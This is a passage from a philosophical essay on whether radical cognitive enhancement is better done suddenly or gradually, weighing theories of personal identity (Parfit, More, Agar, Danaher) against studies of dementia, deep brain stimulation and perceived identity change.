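The first assumption might be wrong in a more basic way, because gaining a capacity needn't break any links. Chapter 4 of *The Diachronic Self* (More, 2014) distinguishes deteriorative changes from augmentative ones. Deteriorative changes weaken or destroy an attribute and put nothing in its place, as when you lose the ability to do sums in your head. Augmentative changes, such as learning a foreign language, keep at least part of an attribute and add to it or alter it. Many changes are mixed. For example, surgeons might replace your eyes and the visual part of your brain with an artificial system that sees infrared and ultraviolet but is worse at night.

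For More, connectedness depends on how many of the earlier person's characteristics the later person still has, not on what share of the later person's characteristics came from the earlier one. By this measure, Judith can acquire perfect pitch, six languages and an interest in topology without losing any links to her earlier self. She loses links only when a new characteristic can't coexist with an old one, as when becoming serene means giving up her anger.

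He argues that the number of links a change breaks depends on the change's extent, not on whether it is an improvement. Someone who improves drastically and all at once may be replaced as completely as if she had suffered a massive stroke. Changes that add to an attribute tend to break fewer links, but only because they usually leave more of the old attribute in place.

More also thinks some links count much more than others. He discusses the philosopher Raymond Martin's example of a painless operation that makes you stronger, kinder, cleverer and whatever else you would most like to be. It works only once, and the more you change, the more of your memory you lose. Martin expects most people to accept, and concludes that we care more about becoming who we want to be than about remaining who we are. More replies that most of them wouldn't be giving up their identity. In his view, memories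 of past experiences contribute little to connectedness, and values contribute most. Nobody who values honesty pictures her ideal self as a liar, so the ideal self will have the values of the person who chose it.

This reply protects Judith best if she makes only one choice. At forty she can choose an ideal that fits the values she has then. On the century route, the Judith who chooses at the sixtieth visit has whatever values she has by then, and nothing in More's argument connects those to the values she had at the first visit. In *Contradictions of the Enlightenment*, Hughes (2011) similarly thinks posthumans would be as likely to change their inherited values as their biology, so if identity depends on values, it won't last through much enhancement.

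Parfit's test requires a person to keep at least half of her characteristics from one day to the next. More sees no reason to measure over a day instead of three hours or seven months, and he thinks Parfit chose half only because it lies in the middle. Suppose someone loses 40 per cent of her characteristics each day and receives new ones in their place. She passes Parfit's test every day, but after four days she has only about an eighth of her original characteristics (0.6^4 ≈ 0.13). According to More, a person probably could not come through this intact unless her core values were mostly spared. He proposes that a person continues as long as she can assimilate the changes, fitting each new belief, desire or ability into the rest of her mind, and that her personality fragments when she can't.

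This supports the second assumption, but the relationship between speed and connectedness differs from the one in the table. In More's account, connectedness falls abruptly once change passes a certain speed. If Judith is changing faster than that, she has a strong reason to slow down. But if a century is already slow enough for her to absorb each change, taking two centuries may gain her nothing. More declines to put a number on the limit, which varies between people, so it is hard to use when deciding how fast to change.

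### Lives that outlast their links

Glannon, whose limit of about 200 years was mentioned earlier, defends the third assumption. In *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives* (2002), he argues that a life much longer than the present norm would be undesirable. His central claim, as Harris (2002) summarizes it in *A Response to Walter Glannon*, is that extending our biological lives wouldn't extend our psychological lives to match. According to Bostrom, the argument rests on the claim that once the links of memory and intention are gone, I no longer have a self-interested reason to care what happens to my body.

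Bostrom also points out that old people often remember their early adulthood well, and that it isn't clear these memories always decline much with time. This is some evidence against a steep rate of loss, but it comes from lives of only eighty or ninety years. Memory is also only one kind of link to an earlier self, since a woman of ninety may remember exactly what she wanted at twenty but no longer want any of it.

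Bostrom's stronger argument is that even if we couldn't remain the same people over several centuries, it could still be better to go on living and developing than to die. This seems right, and it exposes a gap in Glannon's argument as Bostrom presents it. If Judith has no stake in the woman of 300, that woman's existence is neither good nor bad for Judith. That gives her a reason to be indifferent to the later centuries but not to avoid them, and it doesn't make the first two hundred years any worse.

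Bostrom's point about memory also implies, though he doesn't say so, that if better memory slows the loss of links, Judith should have it as early as possible. Suppose she would ordinarily lose 1 per cent of her links a year, and a fully enhanced memory cuts this to 0.1 per cent. If the clinic enhances her memory on the first night, she keeps about 90 per cent after a century. If it instead lowers the rate evenly over the century, she keeps about 58 per cent. For this one capacity, on these assumptions, sudden enhancement preserves more of her than gradual enhancement.

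Even if the clinic does everything right and Judith loses nothing, there is still a problem that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised in 1993. He thought that a mind that never grew couldn't live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. So an immortal mind has to grow, and Vinge asked what fellow-feeling it could have, once it was great enough, for the soul it used to be. He granted that it would still be everything the original was, but vastly more as well.

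More's measure doesn't capture this worry. Suppose Judith has a thousand characteristics at forty, and the woman at the end has all of these and nine thousand others. She has kept 100 per cent of the earlier self, but the earlier self makes up only 10 per cent of her. Growing slowly doesn't change either figure, since both depend only on what she has at the start and at the end.

### Is a sudden enhancement closer to death?

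*Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence*, a practical ethics blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, argues that abrupt enhancement loses something even if the result is the same. For example, a racist who gradually comes to care about people of all races through reflection, experience and moral deliberation passes through many stages, each closely tied to the next. If he takes a pill instead, there may be only a handful of stages, and a non-racist version of him suddenly takes his place. On this account, effort matters for the continuity it provides rather than for its own sake, since it leaves more intentions, deliberations and desires connecting the person before the change to the person after.

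Many philosophers consider a severe stroke a greater loss than the same person's gradual change over a long and eventful life. The stroke is closer to sudden death, while the gradual change is closer to longevity. Near-instant enhancement breaks connections to the earlier self quickly, as a stroke does, so the post concludes that it is closer to death than slow self-improvement is, and therefore intrinsically worse. The post raises the same worry about superintelligent AI, whose improvements might come too abruptly to preserve human continuity even if its goals matched ours.

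A stroke is sudden, and it destroys abilities without giving anything back. Someone who changes over a long life changes slowly but also gains a great deal, so comparing the two cases doesn't isolate the effect of speed. To do that, we should compare the stroke with a slow dementia that ends in exactly the same condition. The dementia may well be preferable because it leaves the patient some good years first, but just as little of her remains at the end. By the same reasoning, an overnight enhancement that takes nothing away lacks the loss that makes a stroke so terrible.

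The claim that the two racists could end up exactly alike also has a problem. The man who changed slowly remembers the argument that first shook him and the neighbour he came to like. The man who took the pill has no such memories, unless the pill also gave him false ones. So they end up different, and the difference may lie in what they got out of the process. A defender could say that they are alike only in how good they are, and that what matters is the history behind it. That is reasonable, but the pill-taker can have a good deal of history too. He may have agonised over his prejudices for years before deciding to take the pill, in which case his new attitudes fulfil a long-standing intention. Judith could likewise spend ten years preparing for her one night at the clinic.

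The remaining claim is that a sudden treatment is worse in the way the post describes if it breaks many links at once and a slower one would break fewer. That claim depends on the second assumption in the table, and the comparison with death gives us no independent reason to believe that assumption.

The morning after the overnight treatment, Judith still has yesterday's plans and remembers where she left her keys. If the clinic has only added things, she is closer that morning to the woman she was at forty than she will be at any later time on either route.

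### How much fading links should matter

Parfit thinks the share of links left is only part of what Judith should care about. He says the value to him of his relation to a future person depends both on how closely connected they are and on how much he likes that person's features. If hypnosis removed his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his addiction to nicotine and all his memories of a wretched life, he would be much less connected to his earlier self, but better off. Judith should therefore find out which links she has lost before she regrets losing 63 per cent of them.

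In *The Diachronic Self*, chapter 3, More goes further with a view he calls transformationism. He thinks a person can reasonably care more about a later stage of herself than is proportionate to the links that remain. She may value her life as a whole, the later stage may be closer to her ideal, or she may have made changing herself one of her main goals. This view suits enthusiasts for enhancement well but offers less to people who never wanted to become a different sort of person, and More accepts that such people exist.

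Parfit also hoped that his view would be a consolation. In the 1971 paper, he suggests that a false belief about identity strengthens egoism, the fear of distant death and the regret that so much of one's only life has gone, and that all three should weaken when we give up the belief. But he also quotes David Hume's warning that philosophical reflection can't weaken our bad passions without weakening our good ones, and asks whether we could lose this egoism, fear and regret without also loving particular people less.

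Hughes takes the consolation furthest. He regards the self as a useful fiction and draws on the Buddhist idea that seeing through it can be liberating. Parfit's own view is milder: people exist, much as nations do, although a nation is nothing apart from its citizens and territory. Hughes explains fading links between earlier and later selves with the example of England, which is more continuous between 1990 and 2010 than between 1990 and the year 1000. He reads Parfit as saying that as our ties to our own later selves weaken, we acquire a growing interest in the welfare of all future people. On this view, at some point you would do better to act for everyone who will be ninety than for the one ninety-year-old who will have your body.

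If this is right, Judith has less reason to choose the century route to preserve her ties, and less reason to buy the treatment for herself when she could pay for somebody else's. Hughes acknowledges that even critics who accept that the links fade scoff at the idea that we could be as similar to other future people as to the person in our own body. The critics have a point about Judith at 140, because 37 per cent of her links is far more than she shares with any stranger. Their point is weaker after five hundred visits, when less than 1 per cent remains.

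## What do studies of people who have changed show about speed?

Whether fast change breaks more of Judith's links than slow change is partly a question of fact, so it makes sense to look at people who have changed. Nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so the nearest cases are people whose minds dementia has slowly damaged, people whose symptoms brain surgery has quickly relieved, and imaginary people in psychology experiments. We can learn from these cases how patients and families react to a change and which changes make someone seem like a different person, but not whether the person is numerically different, which depends on the theories of identity discussed earlier.

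The studies below are hard to use as evidence about speed. A fair test would compare two groups going through the same change, one quickly and one slowly, but none of the studies did this. They cover slow change in some people and sudden change in others, and these cases differ in many ways besides speed.

### Slow change for the worse

Dementia usually develops over years. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) wanted to know what makes relatives feel that a patient is no longer the person they knew. They recruited 248 volunteers from online support groups, most of them patients' husbands, wives or partners. On average, the volunteers had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier. The patients had one of three diseases:

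- 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy, honesty and self-restraint;
- 114 had Alzheimer's disease;
- 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys control of the muscles and served as a comparison.

Each relative rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 64 traits. The researchers analyzed the 15 traits most closely tied to morality and the 15 least closely tied to it. Relatives also answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient still seemed to be the same person underneath. On that question, where 5 meant "completely", the average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life about equally, so general severity doesn't explain the difference.

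Moral change does explain much of it. In a statistical model covering all three diseases, a rise of one standard deviation in moral change went with a rise of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change, other things being equal. Loss of language had a small effect (0.15). Memory loss had no measurable effect, and neither did change in the less moral traits, which included intelligence, curiosity and creativity.

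These results come from a single survey in which the same people judged both the patient's character and identity, so a wife who feels she has lost her husband may remember him as kinder than he was. A fifth of those who started the survey also did not finish it. The finding about memory is less secure among Alzheimer's patients, for whom memory loss had an estimated effect of 0.28. This was not statistically significant, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 114.

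Even so, the survey counts against the idea that slow change is enough to keep a person recognisable. These patients changed over years, and the people who saw them nearly every day had plenty of time to get used to each small loss, but many still came to feel that they were living with a stranger.

The model also included how long each patient had been ill, which provides indirect evidence about pace. Duration made no measurable difference to perceived identity. If two patients have lost equally much, one over four years and the other over twelve, the first has declined three times as fast. So if speed made a loss more alienating, a longer illness should have gone with less perceived identity change for the same amount of loss, and it didn't. This is weak evidence, because relatives had to estimate when the symptoms began, and an average pace can hide sudden drops. The survey also provides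 little evidence about changes as fast as Judith's overnight treatment.

Strohminger and Nichols also found that relationships had suffered, mostly where moral traits had changed, and that perceived identity change statistically accounted for the connection. The causation could also run the other way, since people may start to see a patient as a stranger once the marriage has gone wrong. The researchers tested that alternative and found weaker effects, though a survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

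### Which changes make someone seem different

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports an earlier set of experiments that asked Americans about imaginary changes. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who receives a partial brain transplant after a car crash. Afterwards Jim is either unchanged or has lost one of four things: the ability to recognise objects, his desires, his memories or his moral conscience. Participants rated the claim that the patient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 3.7 when he had lost his memories and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Only the last of these averages is above the midpoint of 4, on the side of disagreement.

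Two of the other experiments bear on speed, although neither was designed to test it. In one, participants imagined pills that each permanently remove a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person who took it. In the other, participants imagined meeting a friend they had last seen forty years ago, when he was 25, and rated how much various changes had altered his "true self". Both scales ran from 0 to 100 per cent.

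| Kind of trait | A pill removes it (209 participants) | A friend has changed over 40 years (79 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61% | 62% |
| Personality | 52% | 45% |
| Basic cognition | Not included | 38% |
| Memory | 39% | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

Moral change scored highest in both experiments, and its score was almost the same whether the change came from a pill or took forty years. The other kinds of change scored lower for the friend who changed over forty years, but these gaps could easily have nothing to do with speed, because the experiments used different lists of traits and worded their questions differently. Participants also imagined the friend only at 25 and at 65, so his gradual change may have seemed as abrupt to them as one caused by a pill.

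The individual ratings are more useful to Judith than the averages. Participants rated becoming racist as altering the friend's true self by 74 per cent and becoming cruel by 71. Becoming better at planning ahead scored 39, remembering experiences more vividly 38, a new liking for classical music 36, and sharper night vision 19. Most of the changes Judith is buying resemble the low-scoring ones, but her wider emotional range is closer to becoming more empathetic, which scored 58. If the clinic made her cleverer without changing her character, her friends would probably still recognise her, whether the change was gradual or rapid.

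Some memories also mattered far more than others. In the pill experiment, losing traumatic memories scored 66 per cent, while losing memories of the commute to work scored 22 per cent. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69 per cent, against 19 per cent for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols think people care about a memory mainly for its connection to their relationships. This fits More's view that values count for more than memories. It is also a problem for any measure of connectedness that only counts links, because such a measure would give trivial memories the same weight as important ones.

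Whether someone changes for better or worse also affects how much they seem to be the same person. In the nineteenth century an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of the railway worker Phineas Gage. He became so much crueller that friends said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers often cite the case as evidence that a large enough change makes someone seem to be another person. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, suspected that Gage seemed different largely because he had changed for the worse. He gave each of 140 people one of two stories, in which a kind Phineas becomes cruel after the accident or a cruel Phineas becomes kind. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), the average rating was 3.26 when he became worse and 2.61 when he became better.

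Tobia's second experiment, also with 140 people, used a story from Parfit about a change that takes years. A young Russian nobleman plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He asks his wife to hold him to this if his ideals fade, and to regard the man who has lost them as somebody else. Years later he wants to keep the land. In Tobia's reversed version, the young man wants to keep it and the old man wants to give it away. The averages were 3.63 for the change Tobia counts as worse and 2.85 for the one he counts as better. (The statistics printed for this experiment don't quite fit together, so it deserves a little less trust than the first.)

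The slow changes scored slightly further from "same person" than the sudden ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if gradual change protected identity, but it is weak evidence because the stories differ in more than speed. One is about cruelty and a head injury, and the other is about politics and a promise. Together, the experiments suggest that a change for the worse seems more like a change of person than a change for the better does, whether it is slow or sudden.

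Tobia finds the same pattern in Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*. Surgery makes Charlie Gordon, who has a mental disability, extremely intelligent, and then the effect wears off. Charlie ends up very much as he began, yet one critic sees his rise as the emergence of his real identity and another describes his decline as a kind of death. The clever Charlie is also more selfish, however, which complicates this reading.

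Whether Judith's change looks like an improvement also depends on who is judging. Her old friends may think she has become a snob, while her new friends may think she has finally become herself.

### Judging that someone is a different person

All four of Tobia's averages fall on the "same person" side of the scale, though participants are firmer about this in some cases than in others. Even when Phineas becomes a man who enjoys hurting people, participants on average lean towards saying that he is still the same person.

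It is also unclear what people mean when they say that someone is not the same person. The philosophical paper *One—But Not the Same* discusses whether the phrase "the same person" expresses numerical identity or only similarity. Tobia tried to avoid the ambiguity by asking participants which of two invented characters they agreed with. Art thinks that one man has changed, whereas Bart thinks that the original man no longer exists and someone else has taken his place. This is clearer than asking whether Gage is still Gage, but some participants may have sided with Bart as a dramatic way of condemning what Gage had become.

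Tobia offers two interpretations. If the direction of change has nothing to do with identity, people's reactions to these stories are unreliable evidence about identity, because something irrelevant is influencing them. If direction does matter, the reactions may reflect something real about identity. The first interpretation seems more plausible. The old nobleman's wife is still married to him, and nobody would think a cruel Gage no longer owed his debts because the man who ran them up was gone. Tobia himself makes the point about the wife, but he also observes that Gage's family and friends were among those who said he was no longer Gage.

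The same caution applies to the relatives of dementia patients. A woman who says her husband is a stranger is reporting a serious loss, and she may be right about it. But she still takes him to the doctor because he is her husband.

### Sudden change for the better

Deep brain stimulation is the closest real treatment to Judith's overnight route. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and a small generator sends current through them. This can rapidly improve movement in people with Parkinson's disease. The comparison is limited because the treatment restores an ability the patient used to have, and few patients ask for it to change how they think.

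Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, assessed 29 patients before surgery and again 18 to 24 months after, using standard scales and long interviews. The patients' movement, daily activities and quality of life improved markedly, but their social adjustment didn't. Their cognitive abilities didn't change significantly. Conflict occurred in 17 of 24 couples, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had jobs before the operation went back to work. The researchers recommended helping patients and those around them cope with "the sudden changes in their existence".

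Conflict seems to have been new in only 5 of the 17 couples. According to Alzforum, a news site for dementia researchers, 12 of the couples had no notable marital problems before the surgery, and conflict arose in 5 of them afterwards. Even in those 5, it is hard to tell whether the surgery caused the conflict without comparing them to similar couples who went through the same two years without surgery.

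Alzforum also quotes a wife from the study. "When he was sick, we were a perfect couple," she told the researchers, but now he wanted to go out and meet new people, and she preferred him "nice and docile". The suddenness of his recovery may have made this harder for her. But she objects to the husband she ended up with, and a slow recovery would have led to the same man. A slower change would have helped only if she had used the time to adjust to him, or if he had used it to include her in his new life.

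Other research gives a little more support to the idea that suddenness matters. *Advance care planning in Parkinson's disease*, a review, describes a study that followed 30 patients and 16 spouses for 18 months. Couples' satisfaction fell most in the first year after surgery and much less in the following six months. We would expect this if people were adjusting to a shock, but satisfaction might also level off because it had already fallen as far as it was going to. *Subthalamic Stimulation Improves Short-Term Satisfaction with Life and Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* reports that patients became less depressed and anxious but no more satisfied with their social relations. It repeats the suggestion that sudden change may be the reason, but does not test it.

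Psychologists call the difficulty of adjusting to being well the "burden of normality", a term from studies of people whose seizures stopped after epilepsy surgery. Someone who has been ill for most of her life may have built her habits, her marriage and her idea of herself around the illness. When the illness goes, she loses her excuse for not working or driving, and other people begin to expect as much of her as of any healthy person. *The burden of normality as a model of psychosocial adjustment* reviews the literature to see whether this model also fits Parkinson's patients after deep brain stimulation, and concludes that adjustment plays a pivotal part in their recovery.

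The model doesn't fit everyone. The patients interviewed for *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* didn't consider themselves cured, and knew the disease was still there and might get worse again. The patient who came closest to fitting the model was a woman who felt she had been given a new life, enjoyed it, and noticed a certain distance from people who hadn't had the operation. AMJ's *Parkinson's Disease After DBS* describes another interview study, in which ten patients were grateful and relieved, and many felt "fully human" again.

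Patients who receive deep brain stimulation for psychiatric disorders describe both reactions. In *The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, one patient says they have become "more like my true self". Another struggled to restart their life after more than two years "completely off the grid", and complained that nobody tells you how to do it. Judith wouldn't have lost years to illness, but on Wednesday morning she would still have the job, friends and habits that suited her on Tuesday.

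The burden of normality is therefore the best evidence in this area that a sudden improvement can be hard on a person. But it concerns the fit between a person and her life, which is closer to narrative identity than to numerical identity. Schüpbach and colleagues recommend preparation before surgery and support afterwards, rather than a slower cure. *Sharing our story individualized and triadic nurse meetings support couples adjustment* describes one form this can take, in which a specialist nurse talked with eight couples about their expectations and everyday problems. Judith could arrange something similar and still have the whole treatment in one night.

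### How good is the evidence that stimulation changes people?

Philosophers often cite deep brain stimulation as a treatment that alters personality. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, examined a literature of more than 1,535 articles and concluded that this claim had gone unchallenged despite little evidence. Theoretical discussions had multiplied, but few studies had collected new evidence from patients. Dozens of articles can repeat one striking case, such as that of a patient who felt like an electric doll, but the repetition doesn't show that the case is typical.

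The critique doesn't show that the changes never happen. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) replied that Gilbert and his co-authors had weakened the case for such changes but hadn't refuted it. They agree that ethical claims should be no stronger than the evidence, but think philosophers still have work to do while the evidence is incomplete. Gilbert had earlier helped interview 17 Parkinson's patients about how stimulation affected their sense of self, for the paper *I Miss Being Me*.

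Part of the trouble is that personality change is hard to measure. *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation* (2015) followed 27 patients from before surgery until a year after it, and found that standard scales missed the changes patients noticed. The scales may be too crude, or some patients may have described changes in their circumstances as changes in personality. Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2020), in *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*, interviewed patients and caregivers partly because few researchers had asked them what they thought had caused these changes.

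The causes are hard to separate. The current may act directly on mood or impulse, the disease continues, doctors often change the patient's medication, and a person who can suddenly walk to the pub may behave differently because she can get there. Only the first would be a reason to think that rapid changes to the brain unsettle the mind itself. The last would apply to any enhancement that gave Judith new things to do, however slowly she acquired it.

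### How well people foresee their own change

Judith chooses her route partly by guessing what she will be like later. Quoidbach and colleagues (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied such guesses in more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older reported. Thirty-year-olds, for example, thought most of their changing was behind them, but forty-year-olds remembered changing a good deal since thirty.

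The mistake can cost money. People told the researchers they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. A separate group said they would pay $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago now.

One weakness is that the main comparison is between different people and relies on memory. The same gap would appear if people exaggerated how much they had changed instead of underestimating how much they would change. This is less of a problem for the concert tickets, because the people who offered $80 were pricing a show they could see now.

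The illusion is especially concerning for the century route. The participants were changing at the ordinary human pace, in steps too small to notice, and they still failed to foresee what they would become. At forty, Judith may picture herself at fifty as the same person with a better memory, and she may make the same mistake again at fifty. If she chooses the overnight route, she may be wrong about what she will become, but she will at least expect to be very different. We can't infer from the studies how large either mistake would be, because none of the participants were planning to change.

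## Would the enhanced person still care about the earlier life?

Judith could keep every memory she has at forty and still lose interest in them. At 140 she might recall each bed of the garden she once planned and not understand why it had mattered so much. Nicholas Agar thinks radical enhancement could well have this effect. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argues that the risk makes such enhancement unwise for nearly all of us, even if the enhanced person would be perfectly happy afterwards. He judges the choice by the values a person has when she makes it, and by Judith's values at forty, ceasing to care about the garden would be a loss.

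### Memories that stop mattering

The philosopher John Danaher wrote about the book chapter by chapter as he read it. In an article for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he sets out Agar's argument about memory in roughly these steps:

1. Memories of the events of our own lives are an integral part of our identity.
2. The brain doesn't record those events like a video camera. It stores outlines, and each time we remember something we fill in the outline with the knowledge, skills and interests we have now.
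3. Radical enhancement would alter all of these so much that a person might be unable, or unwilling, to fill in the outlines of her earlier life.
4. So radical enhancement threatens her identity.

Agar claims only that this could happen and that we would be wise not to risk it. Danaher thinks the argument works whether "identity" means numerical identity or whatever makes a person's continued existence worthwhile, but the argument seems much better suited to the second meaning. A woman who finds her own youth dull is still the person who lived it, but her younger self may have had little reason to look forward to becoming her.

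The third step treats being unable to remember as much the same as not wanting to. Agar's example of inability is Ronald Reagan, who reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar suspects that the outlines of Reagan's memories of being president survived, but that Alzheimer's disease had destroyed the background knowledge he needed to fill them in. We can learn little about Judith from Reagan's case if the clinic only adds things. At 140 she still knows what soil and slugs are, and she can look up whatever she has forgotten.

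The more serious possibility is that the enhanced person would be unwilling to remember the earlier life. Danaher had cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote the article, and it felt like an achievement. A radically enhanced Danaher might find the ride trivial and not bother to remember it. Yet people don't always forget things that have become easy. Many adults remember the day they first rode a bicycle without help, and who was holding the saddle. The memory matters because of what the ride meant at the time, even though cycling has been easy for them ever since.

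Agar also uses the example of Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter* who comes from a world with sixteenth-century technology. Her enhancements make her faster and stronger, let her sense radio waves and allow her to switch off pain. She comes to care less and less about who she was. Danaher points out that her people were backward and patriarchal, which is a good reason to lose interest in them at any level of intelligence. Agar thinks the same would tend to happen without that reason, but a novel isn't evidence of how likely it is. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls his claims about memory speculative psychology with little evidence. Like Bostrom, the reviewer thinks enhancement might just as well strengthen memory.

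If Agar is right, Judith can't rely on her enhanced self at 140 to look after what she cares about now. Danaher compares this to the way game theorists think about smoking. A young man who wants to be healthy in later life knows that, once addicted, he will want to smoke. His future self is therefore an opponent, and he should either never start or find a way to limit what that self can do. The enhanced Judith might be even less cooperative, because people generally care more about their future than their past.

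The comparison is imperfect because the smoker eventually suffers by his own standards as well as his younger self's, whereas the enhanced Judith may not miss anything she loses. But it helps explain how the two routes differ. If Judith enhances herself overnight at forty, she has one future self as an opponent. If she does it over a century, she has a hundred, each wanting nearly the same things as the one before, and she can negotiate directly only with the first.

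### Caring about what comes next

Agar also thinks that Judith at forty would have trouble caring about the life that replaces her current one. He says she lacks veridical engagement, which means imagining an activity accurately enough to care about it from the inside. His examples come from sport and games, and Danaher discusses them in *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014).

Agar expects us to find a race between radically enhanced runners less exciting than an ordinary marathon. When Haile Gebrselassie won the 2008 Berlin marathon in 2 hours, 3 minutes and 59 seconds, people began to ask whether anyone would soon run one in under two hours. Suppose that instead of ordinary haemoglobin, runners had tiny robots in their blood that carried far more oxygen, so that they could sprint for fifteen minutes or longer. A 26.2-mile race would no longer challenge them, and they might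 need one of 262 miles. Most people would also still rather watch humans play chess, even though the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and nobody can imagine thinking like that. But a modest player can read Kasparov's notes and follow his plans, and Kasparov himself must once have played at about that level.

Agar explains this with simulation theory, the theory that we understand other people by running something like their thought processes in our own minds. He argues only that superhuman feats have little intrinsic value for us as we are. Enhanced people might find them thrilling, as adults enjoy things that mean nothing to children.

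Danaher accepts the chess example but not the marathon. He can imagine sprinting and he can imagine running for a long time, so he doesn't see why he can't imagine sprinting for a long time. A very long life also seems imaginable, since it is a longer version of something we already have. His more basic complaint is that Agar seems to explain what excites people without showing that it should guide their choices.

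That complaint seems right. A mother can care a great deal about her daughter's work in a branch of physics the mother will never understand. Agar might say that she cares about her daughter rather than the physics. But Judith can care about the woman of 140 in the same way, and want her to be absorbed in something even if Judith can't imagine what it is.

Going slowly helps with veridical engagement, up to a point. Before each visit, Judith can probably form a fairly accurate picture of having 2.3 per cent more of everything. But at forty she can't imagine the end of the century-long route any better than the end of the overnight one. On both routes, looking back is easier than looking ahead, because the enhanced Judith has been forty. In the same way, Kasparov can presumably still understand what a beginner is trying to do.

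#### Could other benefits make up for the loss?

Agar thinks we can protect the pleasures of chess without giving up the cancer cure that a radically enhanced scientist could find. Danaher (2014), in *Should we bet on radical enhancement?*, explains Agar's reasoning. The pleasures of chess are internal goods, which belong to the activity itself. Cures and prize money are external goods, which we could get in other ways. A pharaoh who wants a pyramid could give his workers robotic limbs or build machines to haul the stone, and the machines are easier to make because they don't have to work inside a living body. Similarly, Agar thinks ordinary researchers with better tools, including artificial intelligence, are more likely to find the cure than radically enhanced ones.

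Danaher puts the choice in the form of a decision tree. With some symbols added, the comparison is between

I + pE and N + qE,

where I is the value of our present internal goods, N is the value of the new ones that radical enhancement would bring, and E is the value of the cure. The chance of finding the cure is p with tools and q with radical enhancement. If p is at least as large as q, then staying moderate is better whenever I is greater than N. Danaher's tree leaves out N altogether, which makes the moderate option look safer than it may be. He acknowledges this, but replies that the new goods are entirely unknown and asks whether it isn't better to stick with what we know.

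This gives Judith a reason to go slowly that has nothing to do with survival. If she enhances herself overnight, she gives up the old goods before she knows anything about the new ones. If she does it over a century, she can try some of the new goods while she still enjoys most of the old ones.

### Growing up a second time

Bostrom has compared enhancement to growing up, both on his own and with the philosopher Toby Ord. The comparison is a challenge for Agar because few adults regret having lost interest in hide-and-seek. In *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), Danaher describes Agar's response. Agar argues partly that children acquire abilities gradually, through practice and effort, whereas an implant could make someone good at mathematics almost at once. The century route could largely avoid that difference. The rest of Agar's response concerns authority.

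Agar defines adulthood as the stage at which someone can make final plans for her own life, so that nobody has higher authority over her basic values. Childhood prepares her for this stage. A child's wishes about the direction of her life lack authority simply because she is a child.

Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, compares an adult who expects radical cognitive enhancement to an eight-year-old. Responsible parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however persuasively she argues for it, because the adult she will become would be better informed and might reject the choice. In Agar's view, an adult who expects enhancement should likewise judge her present choices by what her enhanced self will know. An adult who doesn't expect it can ignore the fact that some vastly cleverer being would consider her marriage, or her lifelong love of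 Jane Austen, worthless.

So the prospect of enhancement undermines what a person cares about even before she is enhanced. It also leaves her without guidance, because no posthuman parents exist to help her avoid commitments she will later regret. The problem might never end, because if every enhanced self wants further enhancement, each is a child compared with the next. Agar's example is Ray Kurzweil's goal of filling the cosmos with our intelligence, which would prolong this childhood for a very long time.

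Danaher finds most of this unconvincing. He thinks that defining adulthood as the stage with final authority comes close to ruling out enhancement by definition. He doubts that any one stage of life should have authority over the others, and notes that philosophers already argue about this when a patient's earlier written instructions conflict with what she seems to want now. The shortage of guides also looks temporary to him, since the first people to become posthuman could advise the next. In his letter, Agar clarifies that authority comes from having rational capacities, even if a person fails to use them, so adults can choose badly without losing their authority.

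Even with this clarification, Judith can't decide whether to go to the clinic by asking which version of her has authority. If she never goes, there will be no enhanced Judith to overrule her. If she does, then on Agar's account the enhanced Judith is the better judge, and may well be glad she went. That authority does give Judith one reason not to go: until the treatments are over, she has to regard her marriage and her garden as provisional. This drawback is greater on the century route, which gives her a hundred years of childhood in Agar's sense, than on the overnight route, which gives her one evening.

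It isn't obvious how much this should worry Judith. Ordinary people also expect to be wiser at sixty than at forty, and they still get married. Agar can reply that their values will probably stay fairly stable, so they have little reason to expect that they will later dismiss what they loved when they were younger. That reply would also apply to Judith if her first few visits changed her only slightly, but it would become less plausible the more visits she planned.

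### Slow dementia

Danaher's best-known point against Agar in this exchange is that the change needn't be sudden. Agar seems to have in mind something like uploading a whole mind to a computer. Danaher asks why a person couldn't change gradually and partially, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. She would end up a very different being, but so does everyone who grows from a zygote into an adult.

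Agar replies that an abrupt change is intuitively more frightening than a gradual one, but that we can still have good reason to resist a gradual one. Becoming demented overnight would be terrifying, but if dementia is undesirable, we should also try to prevent it when it comes on slowly. He favours technologies that would do so.

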